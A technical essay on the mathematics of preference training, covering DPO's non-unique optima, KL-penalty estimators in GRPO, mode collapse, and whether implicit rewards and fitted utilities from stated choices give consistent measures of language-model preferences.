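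Hong, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (2025) that the DPO loss can have several minimizers, only one of which gives an implicit reward linearly related to the true one. They trace this to the Bradley-Terry model, whose best-fitting utilities aren't always unique. For example, if two groups of chess players never play each other, you can't tell from their results which group is stronger.

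In the four-response example, with its uniform reference and β = 1, suppose people compared only Ad with Bc. The target gives these two responses odds of 3 to 4. A policy that writes Ac 92% of the time, Ad 3%, Bc 4% and Bd 1% gives them the same odds. It therefore has the same DPO loss as the target, although it nearly always writes the worst response.

Real preference data are similar, since a prompt often comes with just two responses out of an astronomical number of possible ones. If people judged the pair only once, the loss also keeps falling as the gap between the two widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. The starting point, how responses share parameters, and when training stops then help determine the policy. Hong and colleagues replace Bradley-Terry with an energy-based preference model that always has a unique best fit, and report better benchmark results than DPO.

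### Why chosen responses can become less probable

DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) argues that this is expected. The implicit reward, averaged over the reference model's own responses, is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy differs from the reference. Developers often fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses before DPO, so those responses resemble the reference's typical output, and their log-probabilities should fall on average.

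The argument is correct for typical output, but the chosen response in each pair tends to be better than typical. Suppose we draw pairs from the reference in the four-response example and label them with the true reward. At the exact target, the average log-probability of the chosen responses is 0.01 higher than under the reference, and that of the rejected responses is 0.27 lower. So even perfect training barely raises the log-probability of the chosen responses, and a modest fall doesn't prove that training failed.

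A gradient step on the DPO loss can lower the probability of the preferred response itself. Gopalan and colleagues cite work by Razin, Pal and others on this effect, called likelihood displacement. If every response had its own logit, a step on one comparison would always raise the probability of the chosen response, but shared parameters remove this guarantee. Suppose a one-parameter policy gives the chosen response, the rejected one and a third, unlabelled one probabilities proportional to e^θ, 1 and e^3θ. DPO raises θ to widen the gap between the first two. As θ rises from 0 to 0.5, the probability of the chosen response falls from 0.33 to 0.23 and that of the rejected one falls further, to 0.14, while that of the unlabelled one rises to 0.63.

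This may have happened to Yuan and colleagues' mathematics model, which after DPO was the best of their models at judging solutions but the worst at solving problems. The DPO loss depends only on how the policy ranks the responses in the data, not on what it generates.

### DPO and the direction of the divergence

DPO still differs from RLHF in practice, even with a reward model and many responses per prompt. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu et al., 2024) generalizes DPO to K responses sampled from the reference, with graded labels from the reward model. As K grows, the gradient of this loss approaches that of the forward divergence KL(π* ‖ π), whereas RLHF minimizes the reverse divergence KL(π ‖ π*). Among policies that don't match the target, the two divergences favour different ones, as in the earlier example with "red wine" and "blue sky".

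They propose EXO, which uses the same samples but minimizes the reverse divergence. In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred EXO's output to the dataset's preferred summaries 64% of the time, compared with 52% for PPO and 41% for the generalized DPO. When trained directly on comparisons, EXO reached 55% and ordinary DPO 30.5%. Rafailov and colleagues had found DPO slightly ahead of PPO at summarizing Reddit posts, so such results evidently depend a good deal on the implementation.

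Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited expressiveness of next-token models, citing the hardness results of Lin and colleagues. Those results concern worst cases that a moderate KL penalty makes nearly irrelevant. Limited data and incomplete training seem more likely causes, and they also make two methods with the same target stop at different policies. The theorem also requires many graded samples per prompt, so it only loosely describes ordinary DPO, which uses two responses and one label.

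### How online training estimates the penalty

Computing the exact KL divergence over all responses is intractable, so online training estimates it from the tokens the policy samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that the details of this estimate can change the objective.

K1 and K3 are two estimators of the KL divergence between the policy π and the reference model π_ref, and both are correct on average. K1 is log(π/π_ref) for each sampled token, and its sum over the response is the log-ratio of the whole response. K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π. Unlike K1, it is never negative, and it usually varies less from sample to sample.

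Training needs the gradient of the divergence, however, and a correct estimate of a quantity doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. When the parameters change, the estimate for each response changes, and so do the chances of sampling each response. The full gradient has a term for each effect. A program that subtracts the estimate from the reward keeps only the second term, and one that adds it to the loss keeps only the first. Shah and colleagues tried all four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained to solve mathematics problems:

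| Estimator and position | Gradient on average | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of KL(π_ref ‖ π), token by token | Stable |

The penalty in the second row adds noise and has no other effect. A developer could set β to 0.1, put K1 in the loss, and effectively train without a penalty. If someone later used that β to compute the model's implicit reward, the result would be meaningless.

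GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason, uses the version in the fourth row. Its penalty is the KL divergence with the arguments swapped, so its optimum isn't π*. In the tests by Shah and colleagues at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward scored higher than K3 in the loss. The relative gains on mathematics and university science questions were 6% and 19% for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Smaller values of β also gave higher scores. But these scores measure accuracy, and a policy can become more accurate by moving away from the target for its nominal β.

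### What GRPO converges to

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1-Zero models, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive its stationary policies, meaning those that an update computed from their own samples would leave unchanged. Let a(y) be the average normalized reward of y in such groups, minus the policy's overall average. For every response that the policy still produces,

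π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − a(y)/β)

Where the RLHF target has an exponential of the reward, GRPO has 1/(1 − a/β), and a depends on the policy itself.

The difference is clearest with two possible answers. Suppose β is 0.04 and the reference gives the better answer 10% of the time. The table shows how often each method's optimum or stationary policy gives the better answer, for different gaps in reward between the two.

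| Reward gap | KL-penalized target | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.5% | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| 1 | nearly 100% | 96.4% | 99.9% |

GRPO's result is the same for both gaps because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. With two answers, a reward model that rates one slightly better therefore has the same effect as one that rates it vastly better.

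The implicit reward of the GRPO policy is also misleading. With very large groups, its gap between the two answers is 0.35 if the reference gives the better answer 10% of the time, and 0.31 if the reference gives each answer half the time. At the KL-penalized target, the implicit gap would equal the true gap in both cases. GRPO's normalization also changes the strength of the KL penalty from question to question. For large groups, the effective coefficient is β times the standard deviation of the reward. With a right-or-wrong reward, that standard deviation is 0.5 on a question the policy gets right half the time and about 0.1 on one it gets right 99% of the time.

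Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO comes close to the exponential form of RLHF if it leaves out the division by the standard deviation and weights each penalty by the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. Their analysis ignores GRPO's limits on the size of updates and treats a whole response as one action, whereas practical programs usually apply the penalty to tokens. Training also may not end at a stationary policy. If a correct answer has a reference probability of one in a trillion, the formula gives it a probability near 1, but no realistic number of samples would include it.

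### Collapse onto a few responses

Models often produce less varied text after reinforcement learning. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens because the target distribution already has a single peak under common settings, not because of the optimizer or the reverse KL divergence's tendency to settle on one peak. If so, the collapse is evidence that training brought the policy to the target.

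The 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives two reasons for mode collapse. One is a very small β. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by about 22,000. The other reason is that two responses with equal rewards, such as two correct solutions under an automatic checker, keep the odds they had under the reference, however small β is.

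The first reason is a cause of collapse, but the second explains only why training doesn't add variety, not why variety would fall. With a right-or-wrong reward, the target keeps the reference's odds between correct solutions, so it is exactly as varied among them as the reference was. If training has changed the odds between two equally rewarded solutions, the policy hasn't reached the target.

GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good responses that are rare under the reference, so that the target spreads probability over all good responses. Two responses are equally probable under the target when the rarer one's reward is higher by β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. If one response is 100 times as probable as the other under the reference and β = 0.001, a bonus of 0.0046 is enough. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality.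 But the bonus applies to individual responses, so an answer with many wordings would get a share of the probability for each wording. The reference's weighting otherwise avoids this near-duplicate problem.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a different solution, dividing each reward by the policy's current probability of the outcome. The policy then tends towards probabilities proportional to the rewards, and a KL penalty interpolates between this distribution and the reference. Adding the same constant to every reward changes these probabilities, so the method needs a reward with a meaningful zero, which human comparisons can't supply.

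### A reference that moves during training

The closed form of the target assumes a fixed reference, and some training methods don't have one. In large-scale training of agents, one set of machines generates responses with an older copy of the model while another updates the current copy. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) measures the KL penalty from whichever copy generated the data and doesn't use a separate reference model. The optimum of each step has the usual form, with that copy in place of π_ref.

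When each step starts from the previous step's policy, the exponents add. After k exact steps, the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(k r/β), where π_ref is now the model before training. This is the original target with β/k in place of β, so 100 steps at β = 10 have the same effect as one at β = 0.1. The number of steps therefore matters as much as the coefficient. Periodically resetting the reference to the current policy has the same cumulative effect, and Shah and colleagues note that it can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty.

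Zhang also identifies two ways related objectives can differ. First, his method fits log-ratios by least squares. This gives the same answer as maximizing the penalized reward if the network can represent the target, but may give a different one if it can't. Second, one shortcut is to replace the soft value in each token's target with a plain average, the expected reward under the copy of the policy that generated the data. The product of the token targets then generally isn't the target for whole responses. Using soft values corrects this.

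Even the policy's probabilities are slightly ambiguous in such systems. Zhang notes that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute different probabilities from the same parameters, so a log-ratio depends on which software computes the probabilities.

### Training without a penalty

The strength of the KL penalty varies widely across published recipes. Vojnovic and Yun report that the default β for GRPO in TRL, a widely used training library, was 0.04 in early 2025. Shah and colleagues used 0.005 in their experiments with delayed data, where training was unstable without a penalty. DAPO, a 2025 open-source system for training reasoning models, omits the penalty. So the developers of at least some reasoning models were not trying to reach π*.

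With β = 0 and a right-or-wrong reward, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, whether it gives one correct solution or many. The starting point, the form of the updates and the stopping time determine which of these policies training produces.

In one idealized case, stopping training at time t gives exactly the KL-penalized target for β = 1/t. The case requires natural-gradient updates, a separate logit for every response, and very small steps. Natural-gradient updates measure step size by the change in the policy's distribution instead of the change in its parameters. Under these conditions, the policy at time t is proportional to π_ref exp(t r).

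Ordinary gradient ascent doesn't have this property. Under the same idealization, each logit changes at a rate of π(y) (r(y) − J), where J is the current average reward. So if two solutions are both correct, the logit of the more probable one rises faster, and its lead grows. Suppose the reference policy produces correct solution X 30% of the time, correct solution Y 10%, and a wrong solution otherwise. The table compares the policy during training with the KL-penalized target that has the same accuracy.

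| Accuracy | X, gradient ascent | Y, gradient ascent | X, target | Y, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (reference) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.743 | 0.248 |

The target keeps X three times as probable as Y. Gradient ascent makes X eight times as probable at 90% accuracy and 24 times at 99%, and with unlimited training Y would disappear. Real networks share parameters between responses and are trained with more complicated updates, so the exact numbers will differ. But someone who compared this model with its reference at 99% accuracy would find that training had multiplied the odds of X over Y by eight. They might infer a preference for X, even though both solutions earned the same reward throughout training.

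## Whether the implicit reward is consistent across wordings and questions

At any point in training, the policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. This alone shows little about the model, since even random weights have an implicit reward. The reward is more informative about the model if it stays consistent when someone rewords an answer or asks about a different subject. Several experiments have tested this by comparing implicit rewards with people's judgments of new responses. Other researchers ask a model which outcomes it prefers and fit a utility to its answers.

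### Strings and meanings

The implicit reward is a function of exact strings. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different responses, and nothing in the formula makes their rewards equal.

Even with a sensible reward, the target can favour a lower-reward answer because it has more wordings. Suppose a question has five possible responses, all equally likely under the reference. One gives answer X, and four give answer Y in different words. Let exp(r/β) be 2 for the X response and 1 for each Y response. These weights add up to 6, so the target gives X a probability of 1/3 and Y a probability of 2/3, even though the X response has a higher reward than each Y response.

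We can recover the preference for X by comparing the two models' totals. Training multiplied the total for X by 5/3, from 20% to 33%, and the total for Y by 5/6, from 80% to 67%. The first factor is twice the second, which matches the reward. For a real model, we could sample many answers from the policy and the reference, group them by meaning, and compare the frequencies.

The result is less clear if the wordings of Y have different rewards. Suppose exp(r/β) is 5 for one Y response and still 1 for the other three. The average for Y is then 2, the same as for X, so training leaves the odds between the two meanings unchanged. But X has a higher reward than three of the four Y responses. The claim that the model prefers X to Y is therefore well defined only if different wordings of the same answer have similar implicit rewards.

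### Ranking by probability and by implicit reward

We can rank responses by the policy's probabilities or by its implicit reward, and the two rankings can differ if the reference model strongly favours a response with a lower reward.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the policy gives the response people preferred at least as high a probability as the other one. Most of the preference-trained models tested scored below 60% on common datasets.

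They also calculated how well the exact optimum would do. If a share α of raters prefers y_w to y_l, and people follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum satisfies

π*(y_w) / π*(y_l) = ( π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l) ) × ( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β)

The table shows their results on one dataset, AlpacaFarm. The ideal figures are medians over a range of β, and the last two columns divide each response's log-probability by its length.

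| Model | Accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy, per token | Ideal, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The scores in the first column are below chance. Length probably explains much of this, because people tend to prefer longer responses and every extra token makes a string less probable. Averaging over tokens brings the scores to just above one half, but Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample from such averaged probabilities.

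Small groups of raters may also exaggerate the gap between the models and the ideal. If everyone in a small group agrees, α is 1 and the formula gives infinite odds, so the optimum ranks the pair correctly whatever probabilities the reference assigns. A larger group would usually include someone who disagreed. If 73% of raters prefer a response and β is 0.1, the optimum multiplies its odds against the other response by about 21,000, or 10 nats. A difference in length can easily make the preferred response 50 nats less probable than the other under the reference, and then the exact optimum would also rank the pair wrongly.

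Chen and colleagues prove that correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model can be almost impossible for DPO, and they saw few corrections in practice. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference favours the rejected response by 50 nats. To reverse this, DPO must raise the implicit reward of the chosen response to more than 5 above that of the rejected one. But a pair has almost no further effect on training once this reward gap reaches about 3. If the gap stays there, the policy still favours the rejected response by 20 nats, even though the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. A policy's probabilities can therefore rank many pairs incorrectly even when its implicit reward is highly accurate.

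They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because users get text from the policy, not the ratio. That is fair, but users don't get these particular strings either, since any one long string is extremely improbable. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose along with the win rate, which is how often judges prefer the model's output to another model's. Once the model had moved far from its reference, the two changed in opposite directions.

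*Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes an extreme case. The reference model generates only a good response a and a slightly worse response b, never a terrible response c. People compare a with b, and a policy can fit their choices better than the reference does while generating c most of the time. The implicit reward of c is then infinite, because c has positive probability under the policy and zero probability under the reference.

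### Implicit and explicit reward models

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) tests how well an implicit reward carries over to new data by comparing it with an explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons. The experiments used Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Each trained both kinds of reward model on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, so neither kind had a real advantage. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

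These differences affected later training. Lin, Seto and colleagues started with a Gemma-2B model that judges preferred to GPT-4 10.1% of the time. They gave it two more rounds of DPO on its own responses, which a reward model labeled. The win rate rose to 13.9% when the explicit reward model supplied the labels and to 11.1% when the implicit one did.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained two kinds of reward model from the same language model, with the same comparisons and the same Bradley-Terry loss, so the two differed only in how they computed the reward. The explicit model multiplies the hidden representation of the prompt and response (the vector the network computes after reading both) by a learned vector to get one number. The implicit model uses β log(π/π_ref).

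They trained on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, using six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds for each. Both kinds of reward model ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly on average. They tested them on 200 new UltraFeedback pairs, the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the responses, and three sets of mathematics and code problems. The last three columns of the table show how often each kind was more accurate across the 18 matched comparisons, counting differences of up to one percentage point as ties.

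| Test pairs | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit better | Tie | Implicit better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 22% | 0% | 78% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 39% | 22% | 39% |
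| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0% | 28% | 72% |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models depend more than explicit models on superficial features of the wording, and that explicit models have no such advantage when the subject changes. The chat results support the first claim less directly than they seem to. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit models' scores by 6.5 points and the implicit models' by 6.7. Translation lowered the explicit models' scores more. The implicit models' main weakness already appeared on ordinary new pairs. Razin and colleagues explain this by treating a new pair as a kind of rewording, because it resembles the training pairs in meaning but uses different words.

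A second experiment provides stronger evidence. After training on 1,000 mathematics comparisons from RewardMATH, explicit and implicit reward models both ranked about 97% of new RewardMATH pairs correctly. On the RewardBench mathematics pairs, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Both kinds did slightly worse than guessing on the chat pairs, while on code the implicit models were again more accurate, with 74.0% against 60.4%.

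The implicit models trained on chat did much better on RewardBench mathematics (73.7%) than those trained on mathematics (51.5%). So training on mathematics didn't help, and the scores probably depend a good deal on how the responses in each dataset look. This also makes it hard to say why the implicit models did well on code, which Razin and colleagues leave open. Implicit models don't always do better than explicit ones when the subject changes. When Lin, Seto and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, the explicit model was more accurate.

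Razin and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rule out two other explanations. An explicit model that averaged the representations of all the response's tokens kept its advantage over the implicit one, and removing the reference from the implicit model didn't close the gap.

### Why training can lower the reward of a paraphrase

Their own explanation comes from the effect of a single gradient step. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that training changes only the last layer, so that hidden representations stay fixed. After a step on a chosen response y_w and a rejected one y_l, the explicit reward of another response y changes by

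Δr(y) = η g h(y) · ( h(y_w) − h(y_l) )

where h is the hidden representation, η is the learning rate, and g is a positive number that shrinks as the model learns the pair. The reward of y rises if its representation is more closely aligned with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. Language models tend to give sentences with similar meanings similar representations, so a paraphrase of the chosen response usually gains too.

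The implicit reward behaves differently because it comes from a softmax. Suppose the answers to a question are single words, and the reference gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, "no" 0.3, "sure" 0.2 and "never" 0.1. Training on a comparison that favours "yes" over "no" raises the first logit by 1 and lowers the second by 1. With β = 1, the result is:

| Answer | Before | After | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
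| yes | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| no | 0.30 | 0.07 | −1.40 |
| sure | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.40 |
| never | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.40 |

Training in favour of "yes" lowered the rewards of its synonym and of "never" by exactly the same amount. Neither word appeared in the comparison, so their probabilities fell only because the normalizing total grew. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-word responses and fixed representations, an implicit reward model's accuracy on words outside the training data stays at 50% however long it trains. An explicit reward model can rank such words correctly if the representations are good enough.

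For longer responses, the change in the implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from the training response. A pair of identical tokens raises the reward if the model represents the text before each similarly. A pair of different tokens can lower it, especially when each would be likely in the other's place. Synonyms are likely in each other's place, so raising a response's probability can lower the probability of its closest paraphrases the most.

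To test this with all parameters free to change, Razin and colleagues trained four small models to agree with statements from a personality dataset. They wrote four agreeing responses, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no". The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these responses perfectly, even for new statements. The researchers then tested paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

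A score of 2% is far worse than guessing, so the implicit reward was almost always higher for the disagreeing response once the words changed. The choice of phrases may explain the reversal. Half of the original disagreeing responses and both paraphrased agreeing responses begin with "My", but none of the original agreeing responses do. Training that makes "My" a less likely first word lowers the reward of every response that starts with it. Wording still outweighed meaning, but a different set of phrases might have given a result nearer 50%. On the more varied UltraFeedback paraphrases, accuracy was 58%.

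A utility over strings describes even these models exactly, ranking "yes" above "no" and "nope" above "certainly". But no utility over agreement and disagreement fits both comparisons, and "the model prefers to agree" would predict only the first.

### Ranking answers that the policy can't write

Swamy and colleagues argued that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. This suggests another reason why implicit reward models might do worse, since the same network has to do both. But Razin and colleagues show that an implicit model can learn to judge answers without learning to produce them.

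Their theorem concerns tasks with correct and incorrect responses. An implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if training multiplies the total probability of correct responses by no more than exp(δ/β). If δ is three times β, that factor is about 20. A model that answered correctly once in a million attempts before training could then answer correctly only about once in 50,000 afterward, even though its implicit reward ranks every correct response above every incorrect one.

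They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one correct and one incorrect route. On 200 new networks, the implicit model ranked the correct route higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. When they used the implicit model's policy to generate a route for each training and test network, none of the routes was correct.

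The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test used only one sample per network. If there is only one correct route, a random ordering of ten points has about a 1 in 181,000 chance of matching it. A policy 20 times more likely to find it would still average only 0.13 successes in 1,200 attempts. So the test can't show whether training made correct routes somewhat more probable, but it does show that a policy can rank almost perfectly without generating useful outputs.

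A model can rank correct routes above incorrect ones and still rarely write a correct one. Each comparison involves one correct route and one incorrect route, but a policy that writes a route spreads its probability over millions of incorrect ones. The exact KL-penalized optimum behaves the same way if the reference rarely finds the answer and β isn't very small. Acting on the ranking requires something else, such as a program that samples many routes and keeps the one with the highest implicit reward. Without such a program, "this model prefers correct routes" describes how training changed the odds but doesn't help predict what the model will write.

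### Utilities fitted to stated choices

One can also put the options in the prompt and ask the model which it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 18 open and 5 proprietary models, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes that ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They presented two outcomes at a time as observations about the state of the world, asked which implied state the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders.

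They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley-Terry in which the utility of each outcome x is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model chooses the better outcome 76% of the time.

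Unlike an implicit reward, such a utility can fail to fit. There are 124,750 pairs of outcomes but only 1,000 means and variances, so the fitted utility also predicts preferences for pairs the model wasn't asked about. Mazeika and colleagues found that these predictions were more accurate for more capable models. They also counted preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Independent random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%.

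In other tests, the utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its prizes for larger models. Linear predictors could also estimate the utilities from the models' hidden representations. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This last test matters most for predicting behaviour, although the answers are still only statements about hypothetical choices.

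These regularities are real, and the deflationary argument that every policy has some utility doesn't explain them. But they don't show where the utilities come from. The fitted utilities of capable models resembled one another, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models' pretraining data overlaps. A model that had learned which outcomes people generally consider good could give consistent answers without any preference training.

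Averaging over the two orders also hides one kind of inconsistency, because a model that always answers "A" looks exactly like a model that is indifferent between the outcomes. Averaging is a sensible way to measure preferences between meanings, but the fitted utility then describes an average over prompts rather than the answer to any one of them.

### Exchange rates and framing

The paper's most striking results are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country X:

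U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

They concluded from these curves that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They added that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

The exchange rates are sensitive to how steeply the model's utility rises with the number of lives. Suppose the curves for two countries have the same slope a, and the first country's curve is higher by 1.15. If a is 0.5, one life in the first country is worth ten in the second. If a is 1, it is worth about three. A model whose utility is only slightly higher for ten lives than for one can therefore have an extreme exchange rate because of a small difference between countries.

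A forced choice also can't separate a strong preference from a trivial one that the model applies every time. Someone who must choose between two equally good apples, and always takes the redder one, will seem to have a large utility gap between them. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tests this by repeating the country comparison with a five-point scale, which includes a neutral option that rates the lives equally, and a four-point scale without one. It reports that the four-point scale produced a hierarchy of countries similar to the one in *Utility Engineering*, and treats this as a case of forced choices distorting the result.

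Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities they estimated depend on wording. They asked the questions in seven languages, changed the spelling and punctuation, rephrased the question, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and put the questions after long software-engineering logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from different versions were strongly correlated.

Utilities can correlate strongly between versions of a question across a wide range of outcomes even when close comparisons are unstable. Suppose the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each version of the question shifts every utility by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation between two versions is then about 0.92, but if the true gap between two outcomes is 0.3, each version has about a one in four chance of reversing their order. A model can therefore have a stable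 preference between outcomes that are far apart in utility, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact, while its ranking of closer ones, such as nationalities, depends on the phrasing.

Critics of the exchange rates also argued that the standard question is ambiguous. Hearing that someone saved a child from a terminal illness also tells you that the child was ill, so it isn't the same as choosing whether to save the child. When one critic reworded the template, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. The researchers replied that they had meant each outcome to be judged against an assumed baseline, and agreed that they should have been clearer about whether the two outcomes were mutually exclusive. They added that a prompt specifying this would describe different states of the world, so the utilities needn't be identical.

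That reply is reasonable for any single question. But if every change of wording can be treated as a change in the outcomes, no inconsistency between versions of a question can be evidence against a shared utility, and the fitted utility becomes as hard to refute as an implicit reward.

### Stated choices and response probabilities

*Utility Engineering* assigns utility to outcomes described in the prompt, whereas the target formula assigns it to the responses, which here are only the letters "A" and "B". If training reached the target, the odds of "A" over "B" would depend on their odds under the reference model and on the reward for giving each answer to that question. A stated preference therefore combines the reference model's tendencies with whatever earned a high reward in an answer, which could be modesty or agreement with the user. To find out what RLHF contributed, one would have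 to ask the reference model the same questions. Mazeika and colleagues also warn against treating a reward model as the language model's own values.

A response's implicit reward also doesn't measure how much the model favours the events the response describes. If a user asks for a disaster story, training may strongly encourage a vivid account of an asteroid impact. The same model can still choose a kayak over an asteroid impact whenever someone offers it that choice.

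Razin and colleagues also trained reward models to answer whether each response is correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. These models started from the same language models and used the same chat comparisons as the implicit models. They ranked 71.4% of new chat pairs and 66.7% of the paraphrased pairs correctly, compared with 64.6% and 57.9% for the implicit models. On RewardBench mathematics, the implicit models did better, with 73.7% against 49.7%. So even when both methods learn from the same human choices, a model's answers about responses are a poor guide to its log-ratios.

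*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found a similar gap between questionnaires and open-ended responses in a study of cultural values. Asking commercial models to play a member of a particular culture brought their answers to a standard questionnaire closer to those of people from that culture, but did not consistently improve the match in open-ended responses.
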